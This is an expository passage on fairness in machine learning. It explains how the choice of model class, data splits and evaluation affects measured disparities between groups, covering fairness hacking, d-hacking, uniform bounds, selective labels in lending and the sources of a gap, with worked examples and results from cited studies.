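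These results cover only the extremes, not averages or typical models. Dai and colleagues applied the same accuracy limit to logistic regressions and to all possible assignments of predictions, so the fairest model in the full set had to be at least as fair as the fairest logistic regression. Random draws from the full set could still be less fair than the logistic regressions, as they were in the health data. Dai and colleagues also proved that, for large datasets and small tolerances, the average model in the full set loses as much accuracy as the tolerance allows. A developer who loosens the limit can therefore expect a typical model to be less accurate by about the same amount.

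Their limit depends on an estimate of the best possible rule, so a different estimate would give a somewhat different set. But they repeated the experiments with estimates from boosted trees instead of logistic regression and found no notable differences.

### Mixing several kinds of model

In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) studied good models from several classes at once. They drew 8,000 settings at random for each of up to six kinds of model, including decision trees, neural networks and gradient boosting, which combines many small trees. A model counted as good if its loss was within 5% of the loss of the best model of any kind.

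On the COMPAS data, the set included models of all six kinds. On the car evaluation and breast cancer data, the best models were much better than the best decision trees of one type, so the set included none of that type. When the limit on loss is a percentage above the lowest loss, a better best model lowers both the limit and the margin above the best model. With a 5% margin, if the lowest loss falls from 0.20 to 0.10, the limit falls from 0.21 to 0.105 and the margin falls from 0.01 to 0.005.

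Ewald and colleagues compared these mixed sets with sets that contained only decision trees. The trees usually disagreed more but predicted less well. On the COMPAS data, however, the models in the mixed set predicted better and disagreed more. Adding model classes can therefore raise or lower multiplicity. The study measured disagreement and feature importance, not gaps between groups, and did not examine how the results depend on the tolerance.

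### V-entropy falls, but the uncertainty gap can move either way

Enlarging a class can only lower its V-entropy or leave it unchanged, as Xu and colleagues proved. The uncertainty gap follows no such rule. Each class in this table contains the one above it:

| A predictor may use | V-entropy (bits) | Uncertainty gap, A − B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No features | 1.000 | 0 |
| u | 0.934 | −0.268 |
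| u and v | 0.861 | 0 |
| u, v and group | 0.722 | 0 |

Adding u helps group A and slightly harms group B, and adding v removes the difference between the groups. A comparison of model classes, such as DispaRisk's, therefore has to measure the gap in each class, because the gap cannot be inferred from a lower V-entropy.

Even the rule for V-entropy may fail in practice, because a model from the larger class can overfit limited training data and end with a higher loss on new people.

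### What makes a model admissible

An admissible model is one that the developer could have deployed for the same purpose. To apply this definition, a researcher has to specify which designs count and how much loss is acceptable on which data. The architecture, or general design of the model, is only one of these choices, and the table gives some others for the worked population. In every row, the most accurate rules are right for 65% of people.

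| Choice | Option | Equal opportunity gaps of the most accurate rules |
|---|---|---|
| Features | u only | +30 |
| Features | v only | −30 |
| Preprocessing | Replace u and v with their sum | 0 |
| Hyperparameter | Decision tree with one level of splits | −30, +30 |
| Hyperparameter | Decision tree with two levels of splits | −30, 0, +30 |

A hyperparameter is a setting that the developer fixes before training. Here, replacing two features with their sum eliminates "predict u" and "predict v", leaving only "u and v" and "u or v".

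The decision threshold also matters because the best predictor that uses both features gives half the population a probability of exactly 50%. A cutoff just above 50% turns the predictor into the rule "u and v", while a cutoff just below 50% turns it into "u or v", which approves three times as many people.

The target, the outcome a model predicts, is often a choice as well. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, point out that the target in the widely used Adult dataset is whether someone earns more than $50,000, an arbitrary threshold that greatly affects how accurate predictions are for some groups. A limit on loss can't determine whether a model with a different target is admissible, because the two losses measure errors in predicting different outcomes. Someone has to judge whether the other target serves the same purpose.

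Researchers also differ on whether to include models that ordinary training could not produce. Ewald and colleagues count only models that a training algorithm produces from the data at some setting. This excludes many models that an exact search could find, but it ensures that a developer could have obtained every model in the set.

The limit may also depend on whose data the researcher uses. In federated learning, several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, define good models in three ways: by average performance across the organisations, by performance at a required share of them, or separately for each one. Suppose three equally large hospitals accept a loss of up to three points of accuracy, and a model loses six points at one hospital and none at the other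 two. The average loss is two points, so the model passes the first definition. Under the second, it passes if two of the three hospitals must accept it, but fails if all three must. Under the third, the hospital with the six-point loss would reject it.

Finally, the model class needs some limit. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that if no two applicants are identical, some rule has perfect accuracy on the data used in development and no disparity among later applicants. The rule approves past applicants who had positive labels, rejects all other past applicants, and approves every later applicant. No lender could use this rule, but it passes any test based only on accuracy in the development data and disparity among later applicants. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a definition of an acceptable alternative needs a standard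 of reasonableness, which should take into account how complex the alternative is compared with the original model.

### Testing many choices at once

Simson and colleagues tested how much such choices matter when predicting which low-income Americans have public health insurance. They listed nine decisions, including which features to exclude, whether to group ages into bands, which of four model types to use and where to set the cutoff. They trained a model for each of the 61,440 combinations. They call this a multiverse analysis, after a method that psychologists use to check whether a finding depends on how researchers prepared their data.

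Their metric is the largest gap between any two racial groups in either true positive rate or false positive rate. It ranged from 0 to 1, the widest range possible. Accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%, so any sensible loss limit would exclude many of these models. But accuracy correlated only weakly with the fairness metric (0.19), and many models with similar performance had very different gaps.

How the researchers divided the data into training and test sets accounted for 37.5% of the variation in the metric. The cutoff accounted for 8.1%, and the interaction between the two accounted for another 31.3%. The type of model accounted for less than 1% by itself, although it mattered somewhat in combination with other decisions.

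The large effect of dividing the data is suspicious. The smallest racial group made up only about 0.01% of the training data, and the metric uses the worst pair of groups. A few people in the test set could therefore push it close to 1, and how the data are divided affects who those people are. Much of the variation may come from measuring tiny groups, not from differences in how the models treat people. Simson and colleagues got similar results with five other random seeds, but the small groups were just as small in those runs.

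### Choosing the family to get an answer

Someone can pick the family that produces a convenient result. Suppose a lender uses the rule "predict u" and faces complaints about its 30-point gap. If the lender defines the family as rules that use only u, its own rule is the only accurate one, and it can call the gap unavoidable. It can instead define the family as all rules that are at least 65% accurate, including those that use group membership. Gaps in that family range from −80 to +80 points, so a 30-point gap looks moderate.

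A critic could also use the same broad class with a relative limit and correctly report that every good model has a gap of zero. But the lender may not be permitted to use group membership.

Evaluators can also manipulate a metric without changing the model. Simson and colleagues evaluated each of their models in 28 ways, varying which racial groups they compared, whether they left out small groups, and whether they tested on everyone or only on a subset, such as residents of San Francisco. For 94.5% of the models, the metric varied by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the original evaluation and a perfect 0 under another. Simson and colleagues call the deliberate use of this freedom "fairness hacking".

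The family can also depend on software that the auditor never examined. AutoML tools train many models automatically and return the best. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) compared two such tools, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. They counted a model as good if its score was within a set percentage of the best score from the same tool.

As Woźnica and colleagues raised the tolerance from 1% to 15%, the share of neural networks among H2O's good models rose from 12.4% to 29.9%, while AutoGluon's mix of model types hardly changed. AutoGluon produced more good models, and these mostly agreed with one another. H2O's good models disagreed more, both in their predictions and about which features mattered most. The researchers conclude that H2O users are more exposed to "x-hacking", which means choosing a good model because its explanation is convenient.

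Part of this difference may come from the experimental setup. The researchers capped H2O at 20 models because it ran out of memory, and they measured feature importance differently for its neural networks than for its other models. They did not measure disparities between groups. Still, an auditor who defines the family as "the models our AutoML tool produced" can get a different set by switching tools.

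These tactics would be easier to spot if auditors disclosed their choices. They should state the target, the permitted features and preprocessing, the types of model and their settings, and whether a model may use group membership. They should also give the loss limit as a number, name the model and data used to set it, and list any other model families they tried.

A sensitivity analysis repeats the measurement with several reasonable definitions of the model class. In the lender's case, adding the feature v would show that an equally accurate rule has no gap. Applying both kinds of limit would show that the range of −80 to +80 depends on rules 15 points less accurate than the best one.

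Such an analysis need not cover every combination. When Simson and colleagues used a random 1% of their models, about 600, their estimates of how much each decision mattered had an average correlation of 0.996 with the full results. The rank correlation was only 0.53, so the small sample was enough to identify the most important decisions but not to reliably order the minor ones. Even a complete grid covers only the options that someone chose to include.

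### Evidence on architecture and capacity

*Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues, 2022) compared 29 neural network architectures for face recognition. The researchers trained these models in 355 runs with various loss functions, optimisers and learning rates, using two sets of photographs, CelebA and VGGFace2, with men and women equally represented. For each test photograph, they counted how many photographs of other people the model placed closer to it than a photograph of the same person. The rank disparity is the difference between the average counts for men and women.

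Among models with error rates below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2. Picking the most accurate model was therefore an unreliable way to get a low disparity, although the models with the lowest errors on VGGFace2 did have low disparities.

Dooley and colleagues conclude that bias is inherent in the architectures. A weak correlation can't establish this, because chance differences between training runs would also weaken the correlation. When they retrained the leading models with three seeds each, some models' results varied widely between seeds.

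Their second experiment is better evidence. They took the most accurate architecture and searched 729 variants of it, along with training settings, for models with both low error and low disparity. On CelebA, the designs they found had lower error and lower disparity than every standard architecture with an error rate below 10%. On VGGFace2, the gain was smaller. The new design lowered the original architecture's rank disparity from 0.27 to 0.23 but raised its error rate from 3.56% to 3.66%. The new designs also had lower disparities by race and age on other datasets, though the search had considered only gender.

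The architecture also affected how well a standard bias correction worked. The correction randomly changes some training labels for the group the model serves better. It reduced rank disparity from 2.18 to 0.03 in one of the new CelebA designs, but raised it from 2.27 to 5.46 in another and from 1.96 to 4.50 in a third.

In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) built image tasks with two groups, one harder to classify than the other. The groups had equal size and the same mix of labels, so unbalanced data can't explain the results. In one task, the model had to tell flowers from aquatic mammals in the easy group, and medium-sized mammals from carnivores in the hard group.

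The amplification factor is the accuracy gap between groups when one model is trained on both, divided by the gap when a separate model is trained on each. Across 30 tasks, it was 1.19 for ResNet-18, a modern image network, and 0.84 for LeNet, a much older and simpler one. A gap of 10 points between separate models would become about 12 points in a single ResNet-18 and 8 in a single LeNet.

Bell and Sagun suggest that models trained on both groups favour the group that is easier to learn. In the worked example, a shared rule that can use only one feature has a similar effect, because it has to favour one group.

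LeNet's result is not a reason to prefer simple models, because the simpler networks in the study had poor accuracy overall. Bell and Sagun note that these networks may have had small gaps because they learned little about either group. A fair comparison would include only models whose loss is below a set limit, and LeNet might not meet it.

Greater capacity, the ability to represent more complex functions, doesn't consistently increase or decrease disparity either. ResNet-18 amplified gaps more than LeNet, but widening ResNet-18 by adding units to each layer reduced its amplification factor almost to 1. The factor also changed during training, peaking at around 1.2 early on and then settling slightly above 1, so a developer who stops training early to save time or prevent overfitting may get a larger gap.

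Bell and Sagun found the same pattern in photographs of faces, after balancing the numbers and ages of people in each racial group. ResNet-18 estimated age least accurately for people whom annotators had labelled Black. The accuracy gap between this group and each other group was larger, in all but one comparison, when the model trained on all groups together. Gaps relative to people labelled white were smaller with joint training. The effect of an architecture can therefore differ between groups in the same dataset.

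### Language models of different sizes

Companies also use "family" for a product line, such as the small, medium and large versions of a language model. These versions don't form a set of good models, because they usually differ in capability and nobody has applied a common loss limit. The results on nesting don't apply either, because each version is a single trained model, even though a larger network may be able to represent everything a smaller one can.

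Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM. They studied how the models associate 40 occupations with men and women, using three metrics:

- Neutrality is the average absolute difference between the shares of male and female results for each occupation.
- Skew is the average signed difference, so it is positive if the model produces men more often overall.
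- Stereotype is the average difference between results that match the usual stereotype for an occupation and results that contradict it.

A model that always makes engineers men and nurses women would have a skew of zero across those two occupations, but the worst possible neutrality score.

The researchers first applied each metric to a short artificial test, such as checking which word follows "accountant is". They then had the models write bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users and exercises for people learning English, and applied the same metrics to the results.

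The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was the least biased of the three sizes in all three artificial tests. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons (neutrality in the English exercises and skew in the bedtime stories). A size picked at random would be the least biased in three of the nine on average. The relationship between size and bias also varied from one realistic task to another. Results for Flan-PaLM were similar.

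Lum and colleagues recommend testing models in the situations where people will use them. Their own tests used only one prompt per task, and they generated 30 texts per occupation with Llama 2. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so its rankings help little in choosing among current models.

With one model of each size, the experiment also can't separate the effect of size from chance differences in training. A researcher could do so by running the same tasks on the PolyPythias models, which include ten seeds per size, and checking whether the differences between sizes exceed the spread among seeds.

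## Whether a measured disparity holds on new data and in other models

A researcher who measures a disparity usually wants to draw a conclusion about more than one model and one set of test data. If the result holds more widely, people call it generalisable, but that word can stand for three separate claims:

- **From sample to population.** The same model would have a similar disparity among everyone in the population the data came from.
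- **From one model to others.** Other models in the class would have a similar disparity.
- **From development to deployment.** The same model would have a similar disparity among the people who apply later, who may come from a different population.

Any of these can hold while the others fail. In the worked population, "predict u" has an equal opportunity gap of +30 points, and a large random sample from that population would give nearly the same figure. But "predict v", from the same class, has a gap of −30. If the lender opens a branch where 60% of group A and 40% of group B have u = 1, the same model, "predict u", goes from zero demographic disparity to 20 points.

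### One model tested on fresh data

The easiest case is a finished model tested on people who played no part in training or choosing it. The standard error of its equal opportunity gap is then

√( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

where p is a group's true positive rate and n is the number of people with positive labels tested in that group. For "predict u", whose true positive rates are 80% and 50%, this gives the following margins:

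| Positive labels tested in A | Positive labels tested in B | 95% margin on the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | ±12.6 |
| 1,000 | 100 | ±10.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | ±9.8 |
| 550 | 550 | ±5.4 |

The smaller group limits the precision of a measured disparity. If group B is smaller, testing 100 times as many people from group A hardly helps, because group B's contribution to the margin of error stays the same. Splitting 1,100 people evenly between the groups gives about half the margin of error of splitting them 1,000 to 100.

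The formula does not depend on the model class, so a neural network with a billion weights and a one-feature rule have the same margin if their true positive rates and test data are the same.

### Why a search needs a bound for the whole class

This formula stops working once a developer uses the test data to choose the model. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 20 points, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest of the 100 measured gaps will average about 7.5 points, but the model it belongs to still has a true gap of 20 points. Real models are tested on the same people, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller.

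Testing the chosen model on new data corrects the estimate of its disparity, but cannot establish that every other model in the class has a disparity at least as large. A lender would need to establish that to call the disparity unavoidable, and doing so requires a uniform bound, which is a margin of error that holds for every model in the class at once.

For a class of K models, a uniform bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the approval rate that each model has in a random sample of n people from a group is within

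√( ln(2K/δ) / 2n )

of its true rate in that group. With 1,000 people and δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 points for one model, 7.3 points for a thousand models and 9.4 points for a million. A wide search therefore costs surprisingly little precision, while a small group costs a lot.

Most classes contain infinitely many models, so the bound needs a measure of class size other than the number of models. A common choice is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can match random labels. To compute it, we give each person in the sample a label by coin flip, find the model in the class that matches the labels best, and average the quality of the match over many sets of flips. A class that can match any set of coin flips can also fit any chance pattern in the data, so no useful uniform bound exists for it.

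Laufer and colleagues' rule, which has perfect accuracy on past applicants and no disparity among later ones, depends on such a class because it has to treat each person separately. In the worked population, 50 people share each combination of u and v, so no rule that uses only these features can classify everyone correctly. If the developer adds an application number as a feature, a rule can list the 100 people with positive labels and make no errors.

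Standard methods can also look more accurate on their training data than they will be on new data. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, copies the label of the most similar past applicant, so it is perfectly accurate on the data it was trained on. Laufer and colleagues therefore want to compare models on projected performance, meaning how well each model can reasonably be expected to do on future applicants. They consider a comparison on representative data good enough for two models from the same class, but when the classes differ, they think someone has to judge case by case whether the more complex model has overfitted.

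### What the published bounds guarantee

Coston and colleagues prove a uniform bound for FaiRS, their search for the smallest and largest disparity among good models. With high probability, the mixture it returns has a loss in the population of at most

ε + a term that shrinks like n^(−φ)

and a disparity of at most

the lowest possible within the limit + a term that shrinks like n_A^(−φ) + a term that shrinks like n_B^(−φ).

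Here ε is the loss tolerance, n is the size of the sample, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of people from each group who count towards the disparity. The exponent φ depends on the model class and is at most ½. The bound requires the class's Rademacher complexity to shrink at this rate too, which it does for some common kinds of regression.

If φ = ½ and there are 10,000 people from group A and 100 from group B, the two group terms are proportional to 0.01 and 0.1. Quadrupling the number of people from group B would reduce the total from 0.11 to 0.06, while quadrupling the number from group A would reduce it only to 0.105. The theorem leaves out the constants, so an auditor cannot convert these figures into percentage points.

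In the COMPAS audit, Coston and colleagues measured disparities in the models they found using data they had not used for the search, so those figures don't rely on this bound. But the claim that every comparable model scores black defendants higher than white defendants with the same outcome needs a similar bound, because it covers models nobody tested.

Xu and colleagues prove a similar bound for V-entropy, the lowest expected log loss in a class. Take the lowest average log loss that any model in the class reaches on N examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, it differs from the V-entropy by at most

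2R + 2B√( 2 ln(1/δ) / N )

where R is the Rademacher complexity of the models' log losses and B is a limit on the size of any one log loss.

This guarantee is too loose for comparing similar model classes. Suppose no model gives a label a probability below 1%, so that B is 6.64 bits. With all 299,285 people in the census data that Vasquez and colleagues used, the second term alone is about 0.06 bits at 95% confidence. Their five classes differed by less than 0.02 bits in the uncertainty gap over everyone. Worst-case bounds usually overstate the real error, so the estimates may be more accurate, but the theorem isn't enough to confirm the ranking of the classes. It also covers only the average loss, not the gap between groups.

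A uniform bound also exists for fairness between individuals. *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (Rothblum and Yona, 2018) starts from a measure of how different any two people are for the task at hand, which a regulator might supply. A model is unfair to a pair if their scores differ by more than this measure plus a small allowance. It is approximately fair if it is unfair to at most a small share, α, of random pairs.

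Rothblum and Yona prove that, given enough data, every model in a class of limited complexity that is approximately fair on the sample is also approximately fair in the population, with slightly looser values of α and the allowance. A developer therefore can't find a model in the class with a "false facade" of fairness. Halving the amount by which both values loosen, however, requires data on 16 times as many people.

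A model that treats every pair in a sample fairly may still treat some pairs in new data unfairly. If it treats one pair in 10,000 unfairly, a sample of 1,000 independent pairs has a 90% chance of including no such pair. Tests that allow a small share of unfair pairs, α, also give small groups little protection. A group that makes up 1% of the population appears in about 2% of random pairs, so a model could treat all its members unfairly and still pass with α set at 5%.

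### Fairness overfitting

A model overfits when it does better on its training data than on new data because it has fitted chance patterns in that sample. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies the same effect in disparities. It defines fairness generalisation error as the average absolute disparity on new data minus the average on the training data. The new dataset is the same size as the training set, so the average on new data includes sampling noise and can be above zero even if the model has no disparity in the population.

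In one study, neural networks trained on COMPAS data had a noticeable generalisation error under ordinary training and under three methods that penalise demographic disparity, especially with few training examples. In some cases a fairness method doubled the error. This is plausible because a penalty that pushes the disparity on the training data towards zero will also cancel differences that exist only in that sample.

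Laakom and colleagues derive upper bounds on this error using mutual information. In its simplest form, for fixed group sizes, their bound for demographic disparity is

√( (n/2) × (1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2))² × I )

where n is the number of training examples and I is the mutual information between the trained model and the features and groups of the people in the training data. If training ignored the data, I would be zero and nothing could overfit. The labels don't appear because demographic disparity doesn't use them.

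The middle factor depends on the balance between groups. With 1,000 training examples and I held fixed, the bound is 2.7 times as large for groups of 900 and 100 people as for an even split, and 21 times as large for groups of 990 and 10. For equalised odds, which compares both true and false positive rates, the bound depends on the smallest of the four combinations of group and label. In the Adult income data, the smallest combination is women with high incomes.

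The bounds matched the measured errors well in the experiments, but each plotted point took 1,050 training runs. The bounds also describe an average over possible training sets. A developer who wants to know whether one model has overfitted would learn more, with much less computation, by testing it on held-out data.

Because group balance plays a role, Laakom and colleagues tried a simple remedy, drawing half of each training batch from each group. The table gives the resulting disparities between men and women on the COMPAS test data, in percentage points.

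| Method | 250 training examples, ordinary / balanced | 2,500 training examples, ordinary / balanced |
|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 5.6 / 4.2 | 2.6 / 0.3 |
| HSIC | 10.1 / 5.9 | 9.8 / 0.8 |
| Prejudice Remover | 12.8 / 10.6 | 13.6 / 12.6 |

Balancing lowered the disparity in every case, sometimes by a factor of ten, and Laakom and colleagues say this supports their theory. But the table gives disparities on test data, which can fall without any change in overfitting. With DiffDP and HSIC, balancing also helped most with 2,500 examples, where overfitting should be a smaller problem. Balancing may work mainly by giving the fairness penalty a better estimate of the disparity in each batch.

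### From one model to the rest of its class

Without further assumptions, one model's disparity implies nothing about another's. Knowing how often two models disagree in each group limits how much their disparities can differ. If they disagree about 2% of group A and 3% of group B, their demographic disparities can differ by at most 5 points. The same reasoning applies to the equal opportunity gap if the auditor counts only people with positive labels. "Predict u" and "predict v" disagree about half of these people in each group, so the limit is 100 points, and their gaps differ by 60.

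If two models come from the same training procedure with different seeds, the disparity measured in either one is an unbiased estimate of the procedure's average disparity. But measuring only one model gives no information about how much the disparity varies between seeds.

Family-level measures support more conclusions about other models, but which conclusions depends on the measure. If an exact search finds a range of −5 to 12 points, every model in the class within the loss limit has a disparity in that range on those data. A range taken from retrained models gives less assurance, because the next model may fall outside it. After t independent runs, the chance that the next one has a new lowest disparity is 1 in t + 1, ignoring ties. A best-in-class value describes only the most accurate model, and an average predicts the average of future runs, not the result of the next one.

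### Retraining and keeping the least disparate model

Laufer and colleagues tested whether a developer can reduce disparity by retraining many times and keeping the best result. They measured demographic disparity between men and women on the Adult data (32,561 people and four features, including education and weekly working hours) and the German credit data (1,000 people and five features).

They divided each dataset into training, evaluation and test data. They trained decision trees, logistic regressions and random forests on random resamples of the training data. For random forests, they added a setting in which only the random seed changed. This made four settings per dataset, with 10,000 models in each.

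To simulate a search, they sampled up to 100 of the 10,000 models, chose the one with the lowest disparity on the evaluation data, and compared its results on the test data with the average for the sampled models. They repeated this 2,000 times. The table gives the results, with changes in percentage points. Utility is the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate, and an asterisk means that the change was in the same direction in at least 95% of repetitions.

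| Data | Model and what varied | Change in disparity | Change in utility | Chosen model also lowest on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Decision tree, sample | −4.5* | −1.1 | 73.1% |
| Adult | Logistic regression, sample | −1.7* | −1.9* | 63.9% |
| Adult | Random forest, seed | −0.6* | +1.3* | 29.8% |
| Adult | Random forest, sample | −1.0* | +1.2* | 37.4% |
| German | Decision tree, sample | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1.05% |
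| German | Logistic regression, sample | −1.4 | −0.6 | 1.75% |
| German | Random forest, seed | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.40% |
| German | Random forest, sample | −0.6 | +0.3 | 1.25% |

On the Adult data, the reductions carried over to new people in all four settings. Utility also rose for the random forests but fell for the logistic regressions, which can happen because the search had no limit on loss.

On the German data, none of the changes was significant, which Laufer and colleagues attribute to the small sample and a starting disparity that was already tiny. As the last column shows, the search found the least disparate model on the test data about 1% of the time, roughly the same as picking one of the 100 models at random. The evaluation data were therefore almost useless for choosing a model.

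Even on the Adult data, a developer using random forests would about two times in three reject a model that did better on the test data. Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for this, since a good-faith search will often reject a model that later turns out to be less disparate.

The asterisks show only that the result would hold for another draw of 100 models. They don't show that it would hold for another test set, because all 2,000 repetitions drew from the same 10,000 models and used the same evaluation and test data. This matters less for Adult, which is large, than for the German data.

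Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, worked out when such a search can stop. The expected gain from one more model is the chance that it beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chance of a new best after t models is never more than

1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)).

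This limit holds for every t at once (t = 1 has its own formula), so the developer can check after each model and stop when the possible gain is too small. The improvement can't exceed the lowest disparity so far, since disparity can't be negative. If that disparity is 5 points and δ is 5%, the expected gain from another model is at most 2.2 points after 10 models, 0.37 after 100 and 0.05 after 1,000.

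With limited data, the developer sees only measured disparities, and the lowest of these is low partly by luck. Hays and colleagues assume that the part played by luck does not shrink as the measured minimum falls. Under this assumption, real gains are on average no larger than measured gains, so the limit on measured gains also applies to real ones.

Tests of the method used income, employment and mortgage data and three types of model. The gain from each additional model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10. The guarantee applies only to repeating the same training procedure. If a lender's procedure always produced "predict u", training more models would not help, and the method would eventually show this, even though "u and v" is just as accurate and has no gap.

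### D-hacking

Laufer and colleagues chose models on one set of data and reported results on another. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) describes what can go wrong when a developer uses the same data for both. D-hacking, short for discrimination hacking, means selecting a model because it looks fair on a particular sample, when it may not be fair in general. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, and both can happen by accident.

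To demonstrate it, Black and colleagues trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, using a standard tool for reducing demographic disparity between men and women. They repeated this with ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. The table gives the disparities on the test data, in percentage points.

| Model | Average of ten divisions | Division where logistic regression did best |
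|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

Logistic regression had about twice the average disparity of any other model, but a developer could present it as the fairest by reporting only the most favourable division of the data. The same was possible with the German credit data, where one division gave logistic regression a disparity of 0.8 points. That example is less striking because the four models' averages were all between 8 and 9.3 points, so none was clearly the worst.

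D-hacking differs slightly from the fairness hacking Simson and colleagues described, where an evaluator keeps the same model but changes how to score it. Averaging over many splits of the data makes both harder to hide. Black and colleagues also recommend that developers record every analysis they run and register their fairness tests in advance. A held-out test set alone isn't enough, because a developer who repeats the search until the result on that set looks good has used it to choose the model.

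### When the population changes

All the bounds above assume that new people come from the same population as the data. If they don't, collecting more of the old data won't help. The groups' sizes, their rates of positive labels, the mix of features, and the relation between features and labels can all change. A model can cause the change, as when a healthcare system meant to reduce hospital stays alters who is hospitalized.

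Black and colleagues trained models in one place and tested them in another. The demographic disparity of a logistic regression rose from 8.7 points in Suffolk County, in the Boston area, to 30.6 in a more rural area. In an income prediction task, the disparity of a support vector machine rose from 3.3 points in California to 11.5 in Tennessee. Disparity rose in all eight comparisons, and in both tasks the model with the lowest disparity in the training location did not have the lowest in the new one.

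The changes in ranking are weaker evidence than the increases. All the accuracies reported for Suffolk County match whole numbers of correct predictions out of 127, which suggests a very small test set. The two best models there had disparities of 1.0 and 1.1 points, which are too close to rank with so few people.

### Outcomes known only for approved borrowers

A lender's data can misrepresent its applicants even if the population never changes, because the lender learns whether someone repays only if it gives them a loan. This problem is called selective labels. Suppose a lender in the worked population has always used "predict u", so it has labels only for people with u = 1. The table compares the true equal opportunity gap of four rules with the gap the lender would measure on its past borrowers.

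| Rule | True gap (points) | Gap among past borrowers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| predict u | +30 | 0 |
| predict v | −30 | −30 |
| u and v | 0 | −30 |
| u or v | 0 | 0 |

"Predict u" approves every past borrower, so its measured true positive rate is 100% in both groups and its gap disappears. "U and v" has no gap among all applicants, but it approves 20 of the 40 borrowers in group A who repaid and 20 of the 25 in group B, so it appears to favour group B by 30 points. A lender comparing the two rules on its own records would keep "predict u", even though that rule is the one with a gap among all applicants.

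Coston and colleagues deal with selective labels by fitting an outcome model on funded applicants, which predicts repayment from their features, and applying it to all applicants. One version uses the predictions only where the outcome is unknown, and another uses them for everyone. To estimate a group's true positive rate without knowing every label, they average the group's scores, weighting each person by their predicted probability of a positive label.

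This approach needs two assumptions. Among people with the same recorded features, the funding decision must be unrelated to whether they would repay. Every kind of applicant must also have some chance of getting funded. The lender that always used "predict u" violates the second assumption, since nobody with u = 0 ever got a loan and the data therefore don't show whether such people would repay. A loan officer who notices things the records leave out could violate the first. If, among applicants with the same recorded features, those approved default 2% of the time but those rejected would have defaulted 10% of the time, the outcome model will predict 2% for both groups.

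Coston and colleagues tried the method on 7,414 personal loan applications made to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The bank funded 44.9% of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The task was to predict default while limiting the difference in average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and other applicants. Applicants from disadvantaged regions made 21.7% of the applications and received 19.7% of the funded loans.

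These percentages imply only about 67 defaults in the real data, with about 13 from disadvantaged regions if both groups defaulted at the same rate. Nobody knows which rejected applicants would have defaulted, so Coston and colleagues simulated the outcomes. They used a fifth of the applications to estimate how funding and default depend on the features, then drew a random funding decision and a random default outcome for each applicant. They trained the models as if only the outcomes of funded applicants were known, but could test them on all applicants.

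When tested on all applicants, FaiRS with an outcome model reduced disparities while ranking applicants by risk about as well as the benchmarks did. It ranked them better than every model trained on funded applicants alone, and only one of those models had a lower disparity. When the researchers tested the same models only on funded applicants, every model's disparity looked smaller than it was. The models that did not use an outcome model also appeared to predict better than they did.

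A lender that keeps rejected applications can easily avoid part of this error by computing the difference in average predicted risk for all applicants, since that measure doesn't depend on outcomes. The lender still has to trust its outcome model when it measures accuracy and the equal opportunity gap, which do.

The experiment can't show whether that trust is justified in practice. The simulated funding decisions depended only on recorded features, so the first assumption was true by design. The theoretical guarantee for FaiRS with selective labels also assumes that the outcome model is exactly right. A lender could test its outcome model by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

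## Tracing a disparity to the data, the model class or the training run

A lender that finds a gap between groups could gather more data, record new features, allow a more flexible model or retrain the same model. Each remedy works for only some causes, and the lender can't identify the cause from the size of the gap.

### One gap with four possible causes

Take the best predictor that uses only u, which gives probabilities of 65% when u = 1 and 35% when u = 0. Its squared error for a person is the square of the label minus the predicted probability. In the worked population this averages 0.1825 in group A and 0.2725 in group B, a gap of 0.09. At least four situations produce exactly these figures:

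- **Restricted class.** The lender records both features, but its model class allows only u.
- **Missing feature.** The lender never recorded v.
- **Less predictable labels.** The class allows only u, and v is also a weaker guide in group B. Labels there are positive for 60% of people with v = 1 and 40% of people with v = 0, instead of 80% and 20%.
- **Chance.** Training is equally likely to pick u or v, and this run picked u.

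An auditor who has everyone's label, group and prediction would see the same numbers in each case, but the remedies differ. Letting the model use v closes the gap if the model class was the only problem, but leaves 0.08 of it if B's labels are less predictable. If the lender never recorded v, it has to collect that data first. If the gap came from randomness in training, retraining has an even chance of reversing it.

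### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a gap into three parts that tell most of these cases apart. Consider people with the same features and group. Let p be the share of them with a positive label, f the prediction of a model trained on one random dataset, and m the average of f over all the datasets the lender might have drawn. Then

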